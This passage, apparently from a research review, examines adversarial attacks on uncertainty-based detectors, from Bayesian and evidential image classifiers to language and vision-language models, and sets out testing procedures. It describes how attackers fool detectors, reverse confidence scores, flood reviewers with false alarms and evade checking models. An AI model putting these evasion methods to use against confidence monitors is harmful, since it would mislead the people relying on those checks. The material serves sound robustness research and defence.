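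Carbone and colleagues may have found the zero gradients unsurprising because their theory predicted something similar: with unlimited training data, the average gradient of a Bayesian network is zero on the data manifold. Feng and colleagues don't dispute the mathematics, but they traced the zeros in the experiment to numerical problems. Without those problems, the networks were easy to attack.

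### Averaging in the wrong order

The same code averaged the gradients of the sampled networks' losses, when it should have computed the gradient of the loss of the averaged prediction. Let pₘ be the probability that network m gives the correct class, and p̄ the average over M networks. The two gradients are

- average of the losses: −(1/M) Σₘ ∇pₘ / pₘ
- loss of the average: −(1/M) Σₘ ∇pₘ / p̄

Averaging the losses divides each network's contribution by its own probability, which favours networks that the attacker has already fooled. Suppose again that two networks give the correct class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.0001. For an equal change in logits, the fooled network affects the average loss about ten times as much as the other network does, but the other network affects the loss of the averaged probability about 900 times as much as the fooled one. The attacker should focus on the network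 that isn't yet fooled, since further changes to the fooled one can hardly lower the averaged probability.

Cross-entropy is a convex function of the probability, so the average loss is never lower than the loss computed from the average probability and can overstate an attack's success.

Attacking the loss of the average only partly solves the problem. If the resisting network gives the correct class a probability of 0.999999, its gradient is so small that the fooled network again gets about 100 times as much weight. The capped logit loss that Carlini and Wagner used against dropout avoids this.

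Zhang and colleagues (2021) proposed a training penalty to make Bayesian networks more robust, but their test had more serious errors. Their code took the gradient from a single randomly chosen network and set the step size of PGD to 10,000, although it should normally be smaller than the budget. With a budget of 0.16 on MNIST, correcting the test lowered accuracy from 44.2% to 24.0% under FGSM and from 11.4% to 4.2% under PGD.

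Feng and colleagues found the double softmax and the averaged gradients again in code by Wicker and colleagues (2021), who had trained Bayesian networks to be provably robust. On FashionMNIST, these errors made a Hamiltonian Monte Carlo network appear 40% accurate under attack, when its correct accuracy was about 6%.

### A procedure for testing a detector

Feng and colleagues drew up seven recommendations for testing Bayesian networks. Together with the lessons from earlier attacks on detectors, they suggest this procedure:

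1. Prepare the model. Fix the normalisation layers, leave dropout and other sources of randomness switched on, and make sure that the loss applies softmax only once.
2. Attack the label with an iterated method, averaging the prediction over several sampled networks at each step. FGSM is too weak to serve as the main test.
3. Attack the detector's own measure as well, and combine the two goals in several ways, such as a summed logit loss, separate stages and orthogonal steps.
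4. Record the size of the gradient throughout. If it falls to zero while the label is still correct, rescale the logits or change the loss.
5. Increase the budget until the attack succeeds. If it never does, suspect the attack.
6. If the model still resists, attack one fixed network drawn from it, or the same network without dropout, and try the resulting images on the full system. AutoAttack provides a further check on the label.
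7. Count an image as lost if any of the attacks succeeds on it, and report the share of attacks detected at a false positive rate of 1%.
8. Repeat the test on something harder than MNIST, where many defences have worked that failed elsewhere.

Trying several joint objectives matters because even a well-informed attacker can choose a bad one, as Carlini and Wagner did in their first attack on dropout.

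Very large budgets are useful for checking an attack because the right result is known in advance. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker with an L-infinity budget of 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey. No classifier can then exceed about 10% accuracy on ten equally common classes. With a budget of 1, the attacker can replace the image with a real picture of another class, which the detector should accept as often as any other normal image. An attack that does much worse than this is faulty, however good the defence is.

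Fixing the false positive rate matters because ROC-AUC averages over every threshold, including many that would reject half the normal inputs. If a detector's scores for normal and adversarial images follow two bell curves of equal width, an ROC-AUC of 0.90 means that it catches only 30% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. Average selective accuracy has a similar drawback, but Feng and colleagues' scores for the approximate methods were so low that this hardly affects their conclusions.

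### One-step tests of evidential models

Recent work doesn't always meet these standards. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (Pandey, Choi and Yu, 2025) tested models that output evidence for each class, but FGSM was the only attack it used. It measured uncertainty as vacuity, which is the number of classes divided by α₀, the sum of each class's evidence plus one. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, a network that outputs no evidence has a vacuity of 1, and one that outputs 900 units in total has a vacuity of 0.1.

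Pandey and colleagues were studying how evidential models learn, not proposing a defence, and they used the FGSM attack to illustrate the effect of penalising evidence for wrong classes. Without the penalty, vacuity stayed low as the attack grew stronger. With a larger penalty, vacuity was higher under attack, but the model's accuracy was lower. The failure without the penalty is informative because a detector that misses FGSM will not stop a better attack. The improvement from the penalty is much less informative, since it might disappear if the attack took a few more steps.

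Pandey and colleagues' main finding, that evidential networks can't learn from examples with zero evidence, matters more for testing detectors. These networks convert each logit into evidence with a function that can't be negative, often ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. With ReLU, if all the logits are negative, the evidence for every class is zero, and so is the gradient. In one experiment, an evidential network trained on just four MNIST digits learned two and then stopped, because its evidence for the other two had fallen to zero and they no longer affected the weights. An ordinary network learned all four within a few iterations.

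The same algebra applies to an attacker, who follows the gradient through the same function. An attack that begins by removing the evidence for the correct class can reach a point where the network outputs no evidence for any class. The gradient is then zero, the attack can't continue, and the detector rejects the image because its vacuity is 1. A tester could easily mistake this for successful detection. Working with the logits before ReLU, or raising the evidence for a wrong class from the start, should avoid this problem.

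### A strong attacker on paper

Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet (2026), in *AEGIS*, describe a detector for images from vision sensors and assume an attacker with complete access to the target model. The detector makes ten altered copies of each image, for example by flipping, blurring or compressing it. It then computes five features:

- how often the label changes
- how far the copies disagree with the most common label
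- the average entropy of the predictions
- how similar the copies are in an early layer of the network
- how similar they are in a middle layer

An evidential classifier uses these features to decide whether the image is normal or which of five kinds of attack produced it.

On Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes, the detector's ROC-AUC averaged 0.918 over the five kinds of attack and was 0.942 for PGD. It fell to 0.865 when Boughdiri and colleagues combined PGD with rotation and scaling, a combination the detector was not trained on. For attacks transferred from other networks, the ROC-AUC was between 0.88 and 0.91.

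None of these attacks targeted the detector, so this was a zero-knowledge test, even though the assumed attacker has complete access. Boughdiri and colleagues list adaptive attacks among the remaining risks and note that such attacks had defeated earlier confidence-based detectors.

An obvious adaptive attack would sum the capped logit loss over the altered copies, as Carlini and Wagner did over dropout patterns. If every copy received the same wrong label with a probability close to 1, the number of label changes, the disagreement and the entropy would all be close to zero, as they are for an easy normal image. The attacker would need an extra term to keep the two inner layers stable. It is not known whether this attack would work within a small budget, but it is the most important test for a detector of this kind.

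Even against ordinary PGD, the result is less impressive than it sounds. If the scores for clean and attacked images follow bell curves of equal width, an ROC-AUC of 0.942 means catching about 46% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. It is also unclear how the evidential classifier could have learned to recognise attacks, which make up five of its six classes, since Boughdiri and colleagues write that they trained it only on clean images.

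Common terms for what an attacker knows would make such gaps easier to spot. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea, Fordyce, Davies and Hamin, 2026), a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, among other things. NIST intends the terminology to inform later standards and practice guides.

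### A joint attack on batches of images

Zhou and colleagues came closer to a proper test of their batch detector, USAD. It measures the spread of the classifier's features across the batch and how much each image's features vary when the detector adds slight random noise to the image, 200 times per image.

To set the threshold, the detector repeatedly shuffles images between the batch and the reference set of normal images, and recomputes the difference in both properties each time. It raises an alarm if the original difference is larger than about 95% of the shuffled ones, which limits the false alarm rate to 5%.

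In the joint attack, the attacker maximises the classification loss summed over all the images, minus the detector's score. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 4 on the scale of 0 to 255, the share of adversarial batches detected was:

| Property measured | 10 images, PGD | 10 images, joint attack | 50 images, PGD | 50 images, joint attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 100% | 18.6% | 100% | 61.4% |
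| Response to noise | 48.6% | 38.8% | 100% | 91.4% |
| Both (USAD) | 100% | 81.8% | 100% | 100% |

Testing a detector against only an ordinary attack can be very misleading. The measure of spread detected every batch of ten under PGD but fewer than one in five batches under the joint attack. Combining the two properties helped a great deal.

But the joint attack was probably too short. Zhou and colleagues ran their iterated attacks for five steps, each a fifth of the budget, and gave no separate setting for the joint attack. With five steps of that size, a pixel can get from its original value to the edge of the budget only by moving in the same direction every time. That leaves little room to change the label first and reduce the detector's score afterwards. PGD+ used 80 steps for the two goals. The joint attack also combined the goals in a sum with a fixed weight, which can fail even when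 a successful attack exists.

In an additional experiment, Zhou and colleagues tested USAD against a longer attack, a 200-step version of the Carlini-Wagner attack that also targeted the detector. USAD caught only 44.8% of batches of 50 adversarial images, down from 100% in their main test. They still present this as a success, because a recent detector that judges images one at a time caught none.

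The number of steps may not fully explain the result. The changes were also small, with an average L2 distortion of 0.072 when a budget of 4 allows up to 0.87, and USAD misses many batches even under ordinary attacks when the changes are very small. But an attacker has no reason to make larger changes than necessary, so the claim that USAD withstands adaptive attacks is well supported only for the short attack.

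An attacker can also evade USAD by sending mostly normal images. Zhou and colleagues measured this with ordinary PGD, a budget of 8 and a reference set of 100 images:

| Share of adversarial images in the batch | Detected, batch of 50 | Detected, batch of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65.0% | 96.1% |
| 5% | 15.0% | 39.6% |
| 2% | 5.0% | 11.1% |

At 1% of a batch of 1,000, the detection rate was 6.7%, barely above the rate of false alarms. Larger batches help less than one might expect, because the test's power depends on an effective sample size of

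nm / (n + m)

for n reference images and m inputs. With 100 reference images, this is 33 for a batch of 50 and 91 for a batch of 1,000, and it can never exceed 100. Zhou and colleagues show that halving the share of adversarial images requires about four times the effective sample size. A defender would therefore have to enlarge the reference set as well, while a patient attacker could simply send fewer adversarial images.

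They also tested false alarms on CIFAR-10.1, a separate set of normal photographs. Under the usual threshold, the spread measure flagged 9.8% of these batches and the noise measure flagged 7.8%, instead of the intended 5%. With thresholds that reduced the false-alarm rate to 1%, each measure still detected more than 99.5% of adversarial batches of 50. This is the right way to report a detector's performance, but the attack was again ordinary PGD. The detection rate at the same false-alarm rate against a long joint attack would be a much better guide to how USAD would perform in use.

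## What protection does uncertainty still give?

A detector that fails against a joint attack can still be useful, because dirty cameras and unfamiliar objects also cause errors, and not every attacker knows which defence is in place. The best argument for keeping uncertainty is as one layer of defence among several. Its main drawback is that attackers can target the uncertainty score itself. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers of 2019 to 2023, which are now dated, and the newest study, from July 2026, uses the same kind of network.

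### Where rejecting uncertain inputs helps

Uncertainty works well for filtering out likely errors when nobody is trying to manipulate it. The CIFAR-10 dropout network that Feng and colleagues tested labelled 94.1% of normal images correctly. When the images it was least certain about were rejected, its accuracy on the rest averaged 99.4% over all rejection rates. That average hardly changed when half the images had random noise added with a standard deviation equal to the attacker's usual budget.

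Their CIFAR-10 networks also detected unfamiliar images. When half the inputs were photographs of house numbers, for which any answer is wrong, average selective accuracy was between 77.5 and 80.5, out of a possible maximum of about 84.7.

The benefit against attackers who don't know about the detector is less certain, because it depends on where their attack stops. Carlini and Wagner found that Feinman and colleagues' dropout detector caught 95% of CIFAR-10 adversarial examples from an attack that looked for the smallest change. But in Feng and colleagues' networks, images attacked with ordinary PGD had lower uncertainty than normal ones, so an attacker can evade the detector without trying to.

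An attacker who knows about the detector may still need to change the input more, as Carlini and Wagner did against dropout-based detection, but this helps only if something limits the attacker to smaller changes.

### Training a network to be unsure under attack

Adversarial training normally teaches a network to give the correct label with high confidence for every perturbation within the allowed budget. In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) argued that this high confidence doesn't extend sensibly to larger perturbations or other norms, so the network often makes confident mistakes just outside the budget. They trained the network to become less confident as the perturbation grows, so that a detector can reject inputs with low confidence.

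During training, their attack searches for the change δ that gives some wrong class the highest probability. With K classes, the network then learns to give the correct class a probability of

λ + (1 − λ)/K, with λ = (1 − ‖δ‖∞/ε)^ρ

and to divide the rest equally among the other classes. With ten classes and ρ = 10, one of their settings, the target for the correct class falls from 1 on the original image to 0.64 at a twentieth of the budget and 0.41 at a tenth. Halfway to the limit it is 0.101, which is almost a uniform guess.

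Stutz and colleagues set the detector's threshold to reject at most 1% of the normal images that the network labelled correctly. They then tested it more rigorously than all but a few designers have tested their own detectors, running seven attacks for each of four norms, with up to 50 restarts and 5,000 steps. The attacks maximised confidence in a wrong answer, and an image counted as lost if any of them succeeded. The network had trained only on L-infinity attacks, but it also resisted attacks in the other norms better than networks with ordinary adversarial training did.

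They also gave a small example in which the option to be unsure helps. Suppose there are only two inputs, exactly ε apart and with different labels, and the rarer one makes up 30% of the data. Ordinary adversarial training requires both labels at both points, so even the best classifier gets the rarer input wrong. Their method can label both correctly, since it requires only a uniform prediction on an input moved by the full ε. However, the correct labels then have probabilities of 0.65 and 0.85, so a strict confidence threshold would reject both inputs.

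The defence called CCAT also makes false alarms easy to cause, because it trains the network to lose confidence steeply even when an image has barely changed. By making tiny changes to MNIST images, Chen and colleagues got CCAT to reject almost all of them.

Malinin and Gales trained their Prior Networks to keep predicting the correct class on adversarial inputs, but with more uncertainty than on natural ones. An attacker has to both change the predicted label and remove the extra uncertainty. Because the method combines ordinary adversarial training with a detector, it is hard to tell how much each contributes.

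### How much does the uncertainty add?

*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) provides enough detail to separate the two contributions. It compares several kinds of adversarial training with its own method, EV-AT, using the same networks and training sets. An EV-AT network outputs a Dirichlet distribution with a parameter αₖ for each class. For every training image, PGD searches for the allowed change that alters the values of log αₖ most, and training then penalises the difference in those values.

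The logarithm is useful because applying softmax to the values of log αₖ gives the predicted probabilities. If an attack changes each log αₖ by at most 0.1, each class probability changes by at most a factor of exp(0.2), or about 1.22. But training doesn't guarantee such a limit, because it penalises only the changes that PGD finds.

Their main measure is the share of all inputs that the detector accepts and the model gets wrong, averaged over all rejection rates. Lower scores are better. If e is the model's error rate and A is the chance that a wrong answer has higher uncertainty than a correct one, the score is

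e²/2 + e(1 − e)(1 − A)

The first term is what remains even if the detector ranks every wrong answer as more uncertain than every correct one. The second is the penalty for ranking them imperfectly. Splitting the published CIFAR-10 scores in this way, for AutoAttack with a budget of 8 on the scale of 0 to 255 and the simplest data augmentation, gives the following, with the last three columns in percentage points:

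| Training method | Accuracy under attack | A | Score from errors | Score from ranking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 51.6% | 0.975 | 11.7 | 0.6 | 12.3 |
| IKL-AT | 56.2% | 0.932 | 9.6 | 1.7 | 11.3 |
| EV-AT | 55.4% | 0.970 | 10.0 | 0.7 | 10.7 |

IKL-AT is the most informative comparison because it applies the same kind of penalty as EV-AT to ordinary logits. EV-AT was slightly less accurate than IKL-AT under attack and did better only because its uncertainty ranked the errors better. EV-AT's advantage over standard adversarial training came entirely from its accuracy, as standard training ranked errors slightly better.

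Removing parts of EV-AT gave similar results. Without the penalty for differences under attack, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 56.2% to 1.0%. Replacing the evidential loss with ordinary cross-entropy only reduced accuracy to 55.2%, but it raised the score from 10.6 to 11.7. By the formula above, nearly two thirds of that increase came from worse ranking. Adversarial training therefore provides nearly all the resistance, while the evidential loss makes the remaining errors somewhat easier to find.

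Even this modest gain may be smaller than it looks. AutoAttack is designed only to change the label, so its successful examples often lie near the decision boundary, where uncertainty is high. A 100-step PGD attack was harder to detect. With a different augmentation and entropy as the detector's measure, IKL-AT's score was 14.1 under PGD and 12.1 under AutoAttack, even though PGD changed fewer labels. The published averages imply that accuracy under PGD was about 60%. Using that estimate, A under PGD falls from 0.90 to roughly 0.75 for IKL-AT and from 0.96 to roughly 0.79 for EV-AT, so EV-AT's advantage in ranking shrinks by about a third.

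Neither AutoAttack nor this PGD attack was designed to lower the entropy. A joint attack such as PGD+ would be the natural next test and could reduce A further.

EV-AT did not do better in every setting either. On CIFAR-100 with the simplest augmentation, IKL-AT had higher accuracy under AutoAttack (30.8% against 27.8%) and a better, lower score (24.6 against 26.3).

Such a system has to reject many inputs to be reliable. To keep the risk of error at 5% under AutoAttack, three of the older methods could accept only 18% to 26% of CIFAR-10 images. Sournac and colleagues report that EV-AT could accept substantially more.

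### Attacks that leave the label unchanged

An attacker can damage a system that rejects uncertain inputs without causing any new classification errors. The attack changes the model's uncertainty but not its label, so the altered inputs aren't adversarial examples in the usual sense.

*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) introduced an attack that makes a model's confidence misleading without changing its predicted labels. The attacker changes an image's pixels in steps to lower the model's confidence if its prediction is right, or raise it if the prediction is wrong. If a step would change the predicted label, the attacker tries a smaller one.

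Suppose a model labels 78 images out of 100 correctly, and the attack succeeds completely. The 22 wrong answers now have the highest confidence, so a user who keeps only the 22 most confident predictions gets only errors. The model's overall accuracy is still 78%, so anyone who monitors accuracy sees nothing unusual. In practice, after the strongest attack that Galil and El-Yaniv tried on EfficientNet, an ImageNet classifier, about 20% of the model's most confident predictions were wrong. The attack also worked on deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and SelectiveNet, a network trained with its own rejection output.

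These changes can be smaller than those for an adversarial example, since the image doesn't have to cross a decision boundary. Partial success also helps the attacker, because moving one wrong answer ahead of one correct answer makes the ranking worse. The attacker doesn't need access to the model's internals, because the gradients can come from an ensemble of other networks. But the attacker must know the true label of each image, which makes the attack harder to use on a large scale.

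Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023) removed that requirement in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*. Their most effective attack raises the probability of whichever class the model already predicts, which makes an existing mistake look reliable. It avoids the conflict that makes joint attacks difficult, because in those attacks lowering the entropy at first strengthens the correct label.

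Ledda and colleagues tested dropout networks and five-member ensembles on CIFAR-10, using 150 steps of PGD. With a perturbation budget of 8, the attacks reduced the ensemble's variance to about 10⁻⁶, compared with about 10⁻⁴ for networks trained with dropout. They were surprised that ensembles were the least robust, since ensembles usually give better uncertainty estimates. One possible reason is that the attacker can optimise against exactly the five networks the detector will use, whereas a dropout detector draws new ones. Ledda and colleagues suggested that a larger ensemble might do better, but it would also take more computation to run.

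In the same study, Ledda and colleagues attacked a network that assigns a class to every pixel of a photograph. Such networks are usually uncertain along the edges of objects, and minimising the variance directly didn't remove all of that uncertainty. Pushing every pixel towards "background" worked much better, with a budget of only 2. If a doctor used such a tool to outline tumours, an attack like this could remove both the outline and the uncertainty that would have warned the doctor, though the study did not test medical images.

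### Making unfamiliar inputs look familiar

Detecting unfamiliar inputs is one of the best reasons to keep an uncertainty estimate, but an attacker can undermine that detection too. Feng and colleagues altered only the house-number photographs in the CIFAR-10 test described above, with a budget of 8. A single FGSM step left the average selective accuracy between 73 and 78. After 40 steps of PGD, it was between 15.2 and 15.3 for all three networks, which is as low as the score can go. The detectors rejected practically every normal image before any of the house numbers.

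Hamiltonian Monte Carlo again did better than the three approximations, but it did worse than random rejection when a network trained on pictures of clothing was given digits as the unfamiliar inputs. Under PGD, it scored 45.1 and the approximations scored 15.2 to 21.4, while rejecting images at random would have scored 50.

Adversarial training also limits this kind of attack. In *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024) attacked 23 adversarially trained classifiers from RobustBench, using 150 steps of PGD to push the entropy of each image as low and as high as possible, with perturbation budgets of 8 for CIFAR-10 and 4 for ImageNet. Excluding one network with unreliable gradients, the average gap between the lowest and highest entropy was 0.34 to 0.92 nats on CIFAR-10 (maximum possible entropy 2.30). On ImageNet, it was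 1.35 to 2.27 nats (maximum possible 6.91).

They explain part of this with a two-class model. If the true probability of a class is z, ordinary training leads the network to predict z. Under an attacker who can shift the prediction by β, the best prediction is instead

z − β(2z − 1)

With z = 0.95 and β = 0.2, this is 0.77, which raises the entropy from 0.20 to 0.54. The network is less certain even without an attack, so the attacker has to lower the entropy further to make the network appear certain. The derivation assumes that training reaches an ideal balance between attacker and defender, and Ledda and colleagues present it as a guide rather than a complete theory.

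A narrow range of entropy doesn't make a detector useful, however. A network that always gave every class the same probability would have a range of zero and detect nothing. One of the steadiest CIFAR-10 networks in the study came close to this, with 86% accuracy on normal images but an average confidence about 39 points lower.

The more informative test mixed 8,000 normal CIFAR-10 images with 800 images from ten unfamiliar CIFAR-100 classes. Before the attack, six networks separated the two sets with a ROC-AUC between 0.82 and 0.84. After the attack lowered the entropy of the unfamiliar images, five networks still scored between 0.64 and 0.68, but the sixth fell to 0.35. Its accuracy under ordinary attacks was only two to seven points below that of the others, so accuracy under attack was a poor guide to how well uncertainty would still separate the two sets.

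The study's attack lowered entropy by raising each network's confidence in the label it already predicted. An attacker who wants a new, wrong label must first move the input across the decision boundary, and then also keep the entropy low. That combined attack hasn't been tested on the same 23 networks, so the study doesn't show how well they would detect adversarial examples.

### Raising uncertainty on normal inputs

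Attackers can also make the detector reject inputs that the model would have labelled correctly. Arce and colleagues compared raising and lowering the entropy on a small Bayesian network for MNIST. They raised it on normal digits by steering the averaged prediction towards equal probabilities for all ten classes. They lowered it on unfamiliar pictures of the letters A to J by steering the prediction towards a single class. Lowering it required more distortion, although at an L2 distortion of 0.5 the entropies of letters and digits were nearly indistinguishable.

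False alarms are easy to cause for a geometric reason. Suppose a correctly labelled image has an adversarial example within the budget. The label must change somewhere on the straight line between the two, and at that point two classes are tied for the highest probability. Neither probability can exceed 0.5, so the predictive entropy is at least log 2, or 0.693 nats. The attacker needs less distortion to reach this point than to reach the adversarial example.

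Any detector with an entropy threshold below 0.693 will therefore reject some allowed version of every image that has an adversarial example. In Sournac and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 test, AutoAttack reduced EV-AT's accuracy from 88.2% to 55.4%, so an attacker could trigger a false alarm on at least those 33% of images. Adversarially trained networks often have high entropy on normal images too, so the defender may need a threshold above 0.693. However, an image on which the network is evenly split between two classes can then pass.

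This argument applies to entropy but not to measures of disagreement, which can stay at zero if all the sampled networks reach the tie at the same input.

The attacker may not need full knowledge of the model. Arce and colleagues attacked a Bayesian network that predicts wine quality from 11 chemical measurements, trying to shift its whole predictive distribution towards higher values and more uncertainty. Attackers who didn't know the network's architecture, or had only a third of the training data, did nearly as well as those who knew everything. Only those limited to the seven least informative measurements did much worse. This is a small regression problem, so the results are only suggestive for images.

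### What a flood of false alarms does

The harm from false alarms depends on what happens to rejected inputs. Suppose they go to reviewers who can check 200 a day. If the system receives 10,000 normal inputs a day and has a false positive rate of 1%, the reviewers can easily handle the usual 100 false alarms plus 10 alarms from real attacks. If an attacker causes 1,000 more false alarms that day, the total rises to 1,110, and reviewers who pick 200 at random have only an 18% chance of checking each real attack.

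Raising the threshold until only 200 alarms remain could be worse. The attacker can give the decoys very high uncertainty and the real attacks only moderate uncertainty, so the real attacks fall below the new threshold while the decoys stay above it. A system that automatically keeps the number of alarms constant would raise the threshold without anyone noticing. Keeping the threshold fixed prevents this but leaves the reviewers overloaded.

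An attacker who can submit any input may be able to raise enough alarms with random noise or unrelated pictures. Subtle changes matter more when the inputs belong to other people. Ledda and colleagues (2024) describe a hypothetical attacker without any medical knowledge who raises the uncertainty on every patient's data, so that a hospital orders unnecessary tests. Neither this scenario nor the arithmetic above shows how real reviewers would react. Reviewers who see hundreds of harmless cases might also start approving cases too quickly, which would help an attacker even if the team had enough time.

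### When the layer is worth its cost

Uncertainty is most clearly worth using when the main danger is accidental and someone can easily deal with a rejected input. A photo-sorting service can ask the user to label an unclear picture, so a false alarm does little harm. A car's braking system can't wait for a reviewer, so its designers need a safe fallback, and they must assume that an attacker can trigger it.

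If deliberate attacks are a serious concern, the classifier should be made resistant to them before a detector is added. Adversarial training provides most of the protection in the experiments above, and it limits how far an attacker can move the entropy. The defender should then test the same trained network with and without the detector under a joint attack, at a rejection rate the reviewers can handle. The difference between the two results is the protection added by using uncertainty.

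The defender also has to plan for false alarms. Setting the threshold on trusted data keeps an attacker from shifting it through ordinary traffic, and limiting how many reviews one sender can trigger makes it harder to flood the system with false alarms. These measures don't help if the attacker can alter inputs from many honest senders.

Computation is less of an obstacle than it used to be for some methods. EV-AT needs only one pass through the network, whereas Monte Carlo dropout typically needs 20 to 100. A score that takes little computation and catches ordinary mistakes can be worth using even if it adds nothing against an informed attacker, but a computationally heavy score that the defender wants solely for security is worth using only if tests show a gain under the joint attack.

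## Do such attacks work on language models' uncertainty?

Attackers can manipulate the confidence of language models, as they can with image classifiers. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, altered inputs lowered models' confidence in correct answers, raised it in wrong ones and misled systems that use confidence to decide when a stronger model should take over. There is less evidence than for image classifiers, and most of it comes from models far weaker than the best ones of late 2026. The largest gap is that nobody appears to have published an attack that makes a model answer wrongly and is also designed to lower its semantic entropy, a score based on disagreement among sampled answers.

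### Scores for a written answer

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The simplest uncertainty scores are the probability of the chosen token and the entropy over all the candidates.

For an answer of T tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_T, the perplexity is

PPL = (p₁ · p₂ · … · p_T)^(−1/T)

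Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 have a perplexity of 1.41. Its inverse, 0.71, is the geometric mean of the probabilities and can serve as a confidence score. Some defenders also compute the perplexity of the question to filter out unnatural text. Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025) found in *Rerouting LLM Routers* that attackers can evade such filters.

Token scores can mistake a choice of wording for doubt. If a model is equally likely to write "Paris" and "It's Paris", neither answer has a probability above 0.5, although the meaning is certain. Semantic entropy corrects for this. As *OpenHalDet* (2026) describes it, the defender samples several answers, groups those that imply each other, and computes

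SE = −Σ_c p_c log p_c

where p_c is the share of the probability in group c. Suppose that out of ten equally weighted answers, seven mean Paris and three mean Lyon. The semantic entropy is 0.61 nats, however many wordings there are. Sampling makes the score costly to compute, although *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) reports a method that needs 41% fewer samples on average for the same performance.

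The defender can also ask the model to state its confidence, for example as "B, 80%". This works even when a company lets users see only the model's text.

As with dropout variance, a model looks certain when its samples agree on a wrong answer. If a model gives an answer with the same wrong meaning 95% of the time, ten samples will all agree on it 60% of the time, and in those cases the semantic entropy will be zero.

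### Why text is harder to attack than pixels

An attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount, as they could a pixel's brightness, so they have to replace, add or remove whole tokens. They can use a gradient only to suggest which replacements to try. Text also lacks an agreed measure of distortion. Changing "24 = 2p" to "24 = 3p" alters only one character, but it changes the correct value of p. *SECA* (2025) therefore requires an altered question to keep its meaning and read naturally. These requirements are harder to check than an L2 norm, which makes attacks from different papers difficult to compare.

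Deciding whether an attack worked takes more effort, because a correct answer can be worded in many ways. Attackers also have no access to the gradients of many commercial models.

These obstacles don't prevent attacks on the answer itself. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) used paraphrases to make models give answers unfaithful to the text they were given. The attack worked without access to the models' internals, even on Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, the strongest model tested, but it wasn't designed to control the models' confidence. Confidence scores can also help an attacker. *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) used a model's stated confidence to guide a search for word changes that would cause a wrong answer.

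Models that accept images are easier to attack, because the attacker can use gradients to alter the pixels without changing the question. Experiments on these models most closely match the image-classifier experiments.

### Reversing confidence without changing the answer

Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, attacked four models with 2 to 12 billion parameters, including Gemma-3-12B. The models answered questions about photographs from three benchmarks, and the attacker could change each pixel by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The answer had to stay the same, character for character, and they rejected any change that altered it once the image was saved.

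They tested seven scores, including token probability, the stability of the answer when they disturbed the network internally, and probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict from a model's internal activations whether its answer is right. The ROC-AUC here is the chance that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. With 1,000 questions for each model and benchmark, half answered correctly, the median ROC-AUC over the seven scores was between 0.72 and 0.83 before the attack.

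An attacker who knew which answers were correct lowered the confidence scores for those answers and raised them for the wrong ones. The median result fell to 0.09 or less for every combination of model and benchmark. Of the 84 individual results, 83 were below 0.5, which means that wrong answers usually received higher confidence scores than correct ones.

A real attacker may not know the correct answers, so Khanmohammadi and colleagues also tried lowering the confidence of answers that started with high confidence and raising that of the rest. For the two scores they could test fairly this way, the ROC-AUC fell to between 0.26 and 0.46. This attack is weaker because it relies on the model's original confidence being informative. For example, exactly reversing a ranking with a ROC-AUC of 0.78 would give 0.22.

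Like Galil and El-Yaniv's attack on image classifiers, this attack makes existing errors look reliable without creating new ones. *Calibration Attacks* (2024) had already described several versions for classifiers, and the newer result extends the attack to complete written answers.

Longer answers offer some protection. When the four models wrote longer answers, typically of 25 to 97 tokens, the two main probes still fell below 0.5 on two models but stayed between 0.58 and 0.62 on the other two. Token probability failed on all four. Khanmohammadi and colleagues could not explain why the models differed.

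Training the probes against the attack made them more resistant to it, but they performed worse when there was no attack. On one benchmark, a lightly trained probe for Gemma scored 0.865 without an attack and 0.061 with one. The most resistant version scored 0.385 under attack, but only 0.629 without one. This training changed only the probes, not the models, so adversarial training of the whole network might do better.

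They also asked a separate model to check each answer. How well this worked depended on the attacker's access to the checking model:

| Attacker's access to the checking model | Average ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| No attack | 0.655 |
| None, but the image was altered to fool the answering model | 0.571 |
| Can see whether it accepts an answer | 0.601 |
| Can see its score | 0.480 |
| Full access | 0.287 |

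Keeping the checking model secret clearly helps, although this check was weaker than the internal scores even without an attack. The attack needs gradients from the answering model and a separate search for each image, and the altered images don't work well on other models. Strong JPEG compression narrowed the range over which the attacker could move the scores by a quarter to two thirds.

### Confidence stated in words

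The most detailed study of attacks on stated confidence is *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2025), whose attacks require only the ability to send the model questions. Obadinma and Zhu tested Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 on medical questions, common misconceptions and questions that require several steps of reasoning. They also ran smaller tests on Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o, and all four models are now old.

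Two attacks on a language model's stated confidence remove each word of the input in turn to see which ones affect the confidence most, then replace those words with synonyms or misspellings. Another randomly substitutes, swaps or removes words, searching for a version that lowers the confidence. On Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, this random search succeeded for 42.5% of the questions and lowered confidence on those by an average of 17.6 percentage points. Over all questions, the average drop was 7.6 points. For GPT-4o, it was 4.8 points with the same method and 6.6 with a method based on misspellings and synonyms.

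The random search also changed 42% of the answers that had been correct. Some of these changes may be reasonable, because removing a word can alter a question's meaning even when the texts remain similar, as the attack required.

Adding a fixed string of words to the model's instructions sometimes had a larger effect. On Llama-3-8B, the best string lowered average confidence by 29.5 points in one setting and 10.3 points across all settings, compared with 0.3 for random words about uncertainty. On GPT-3.5, the average drop was 1.6 points.

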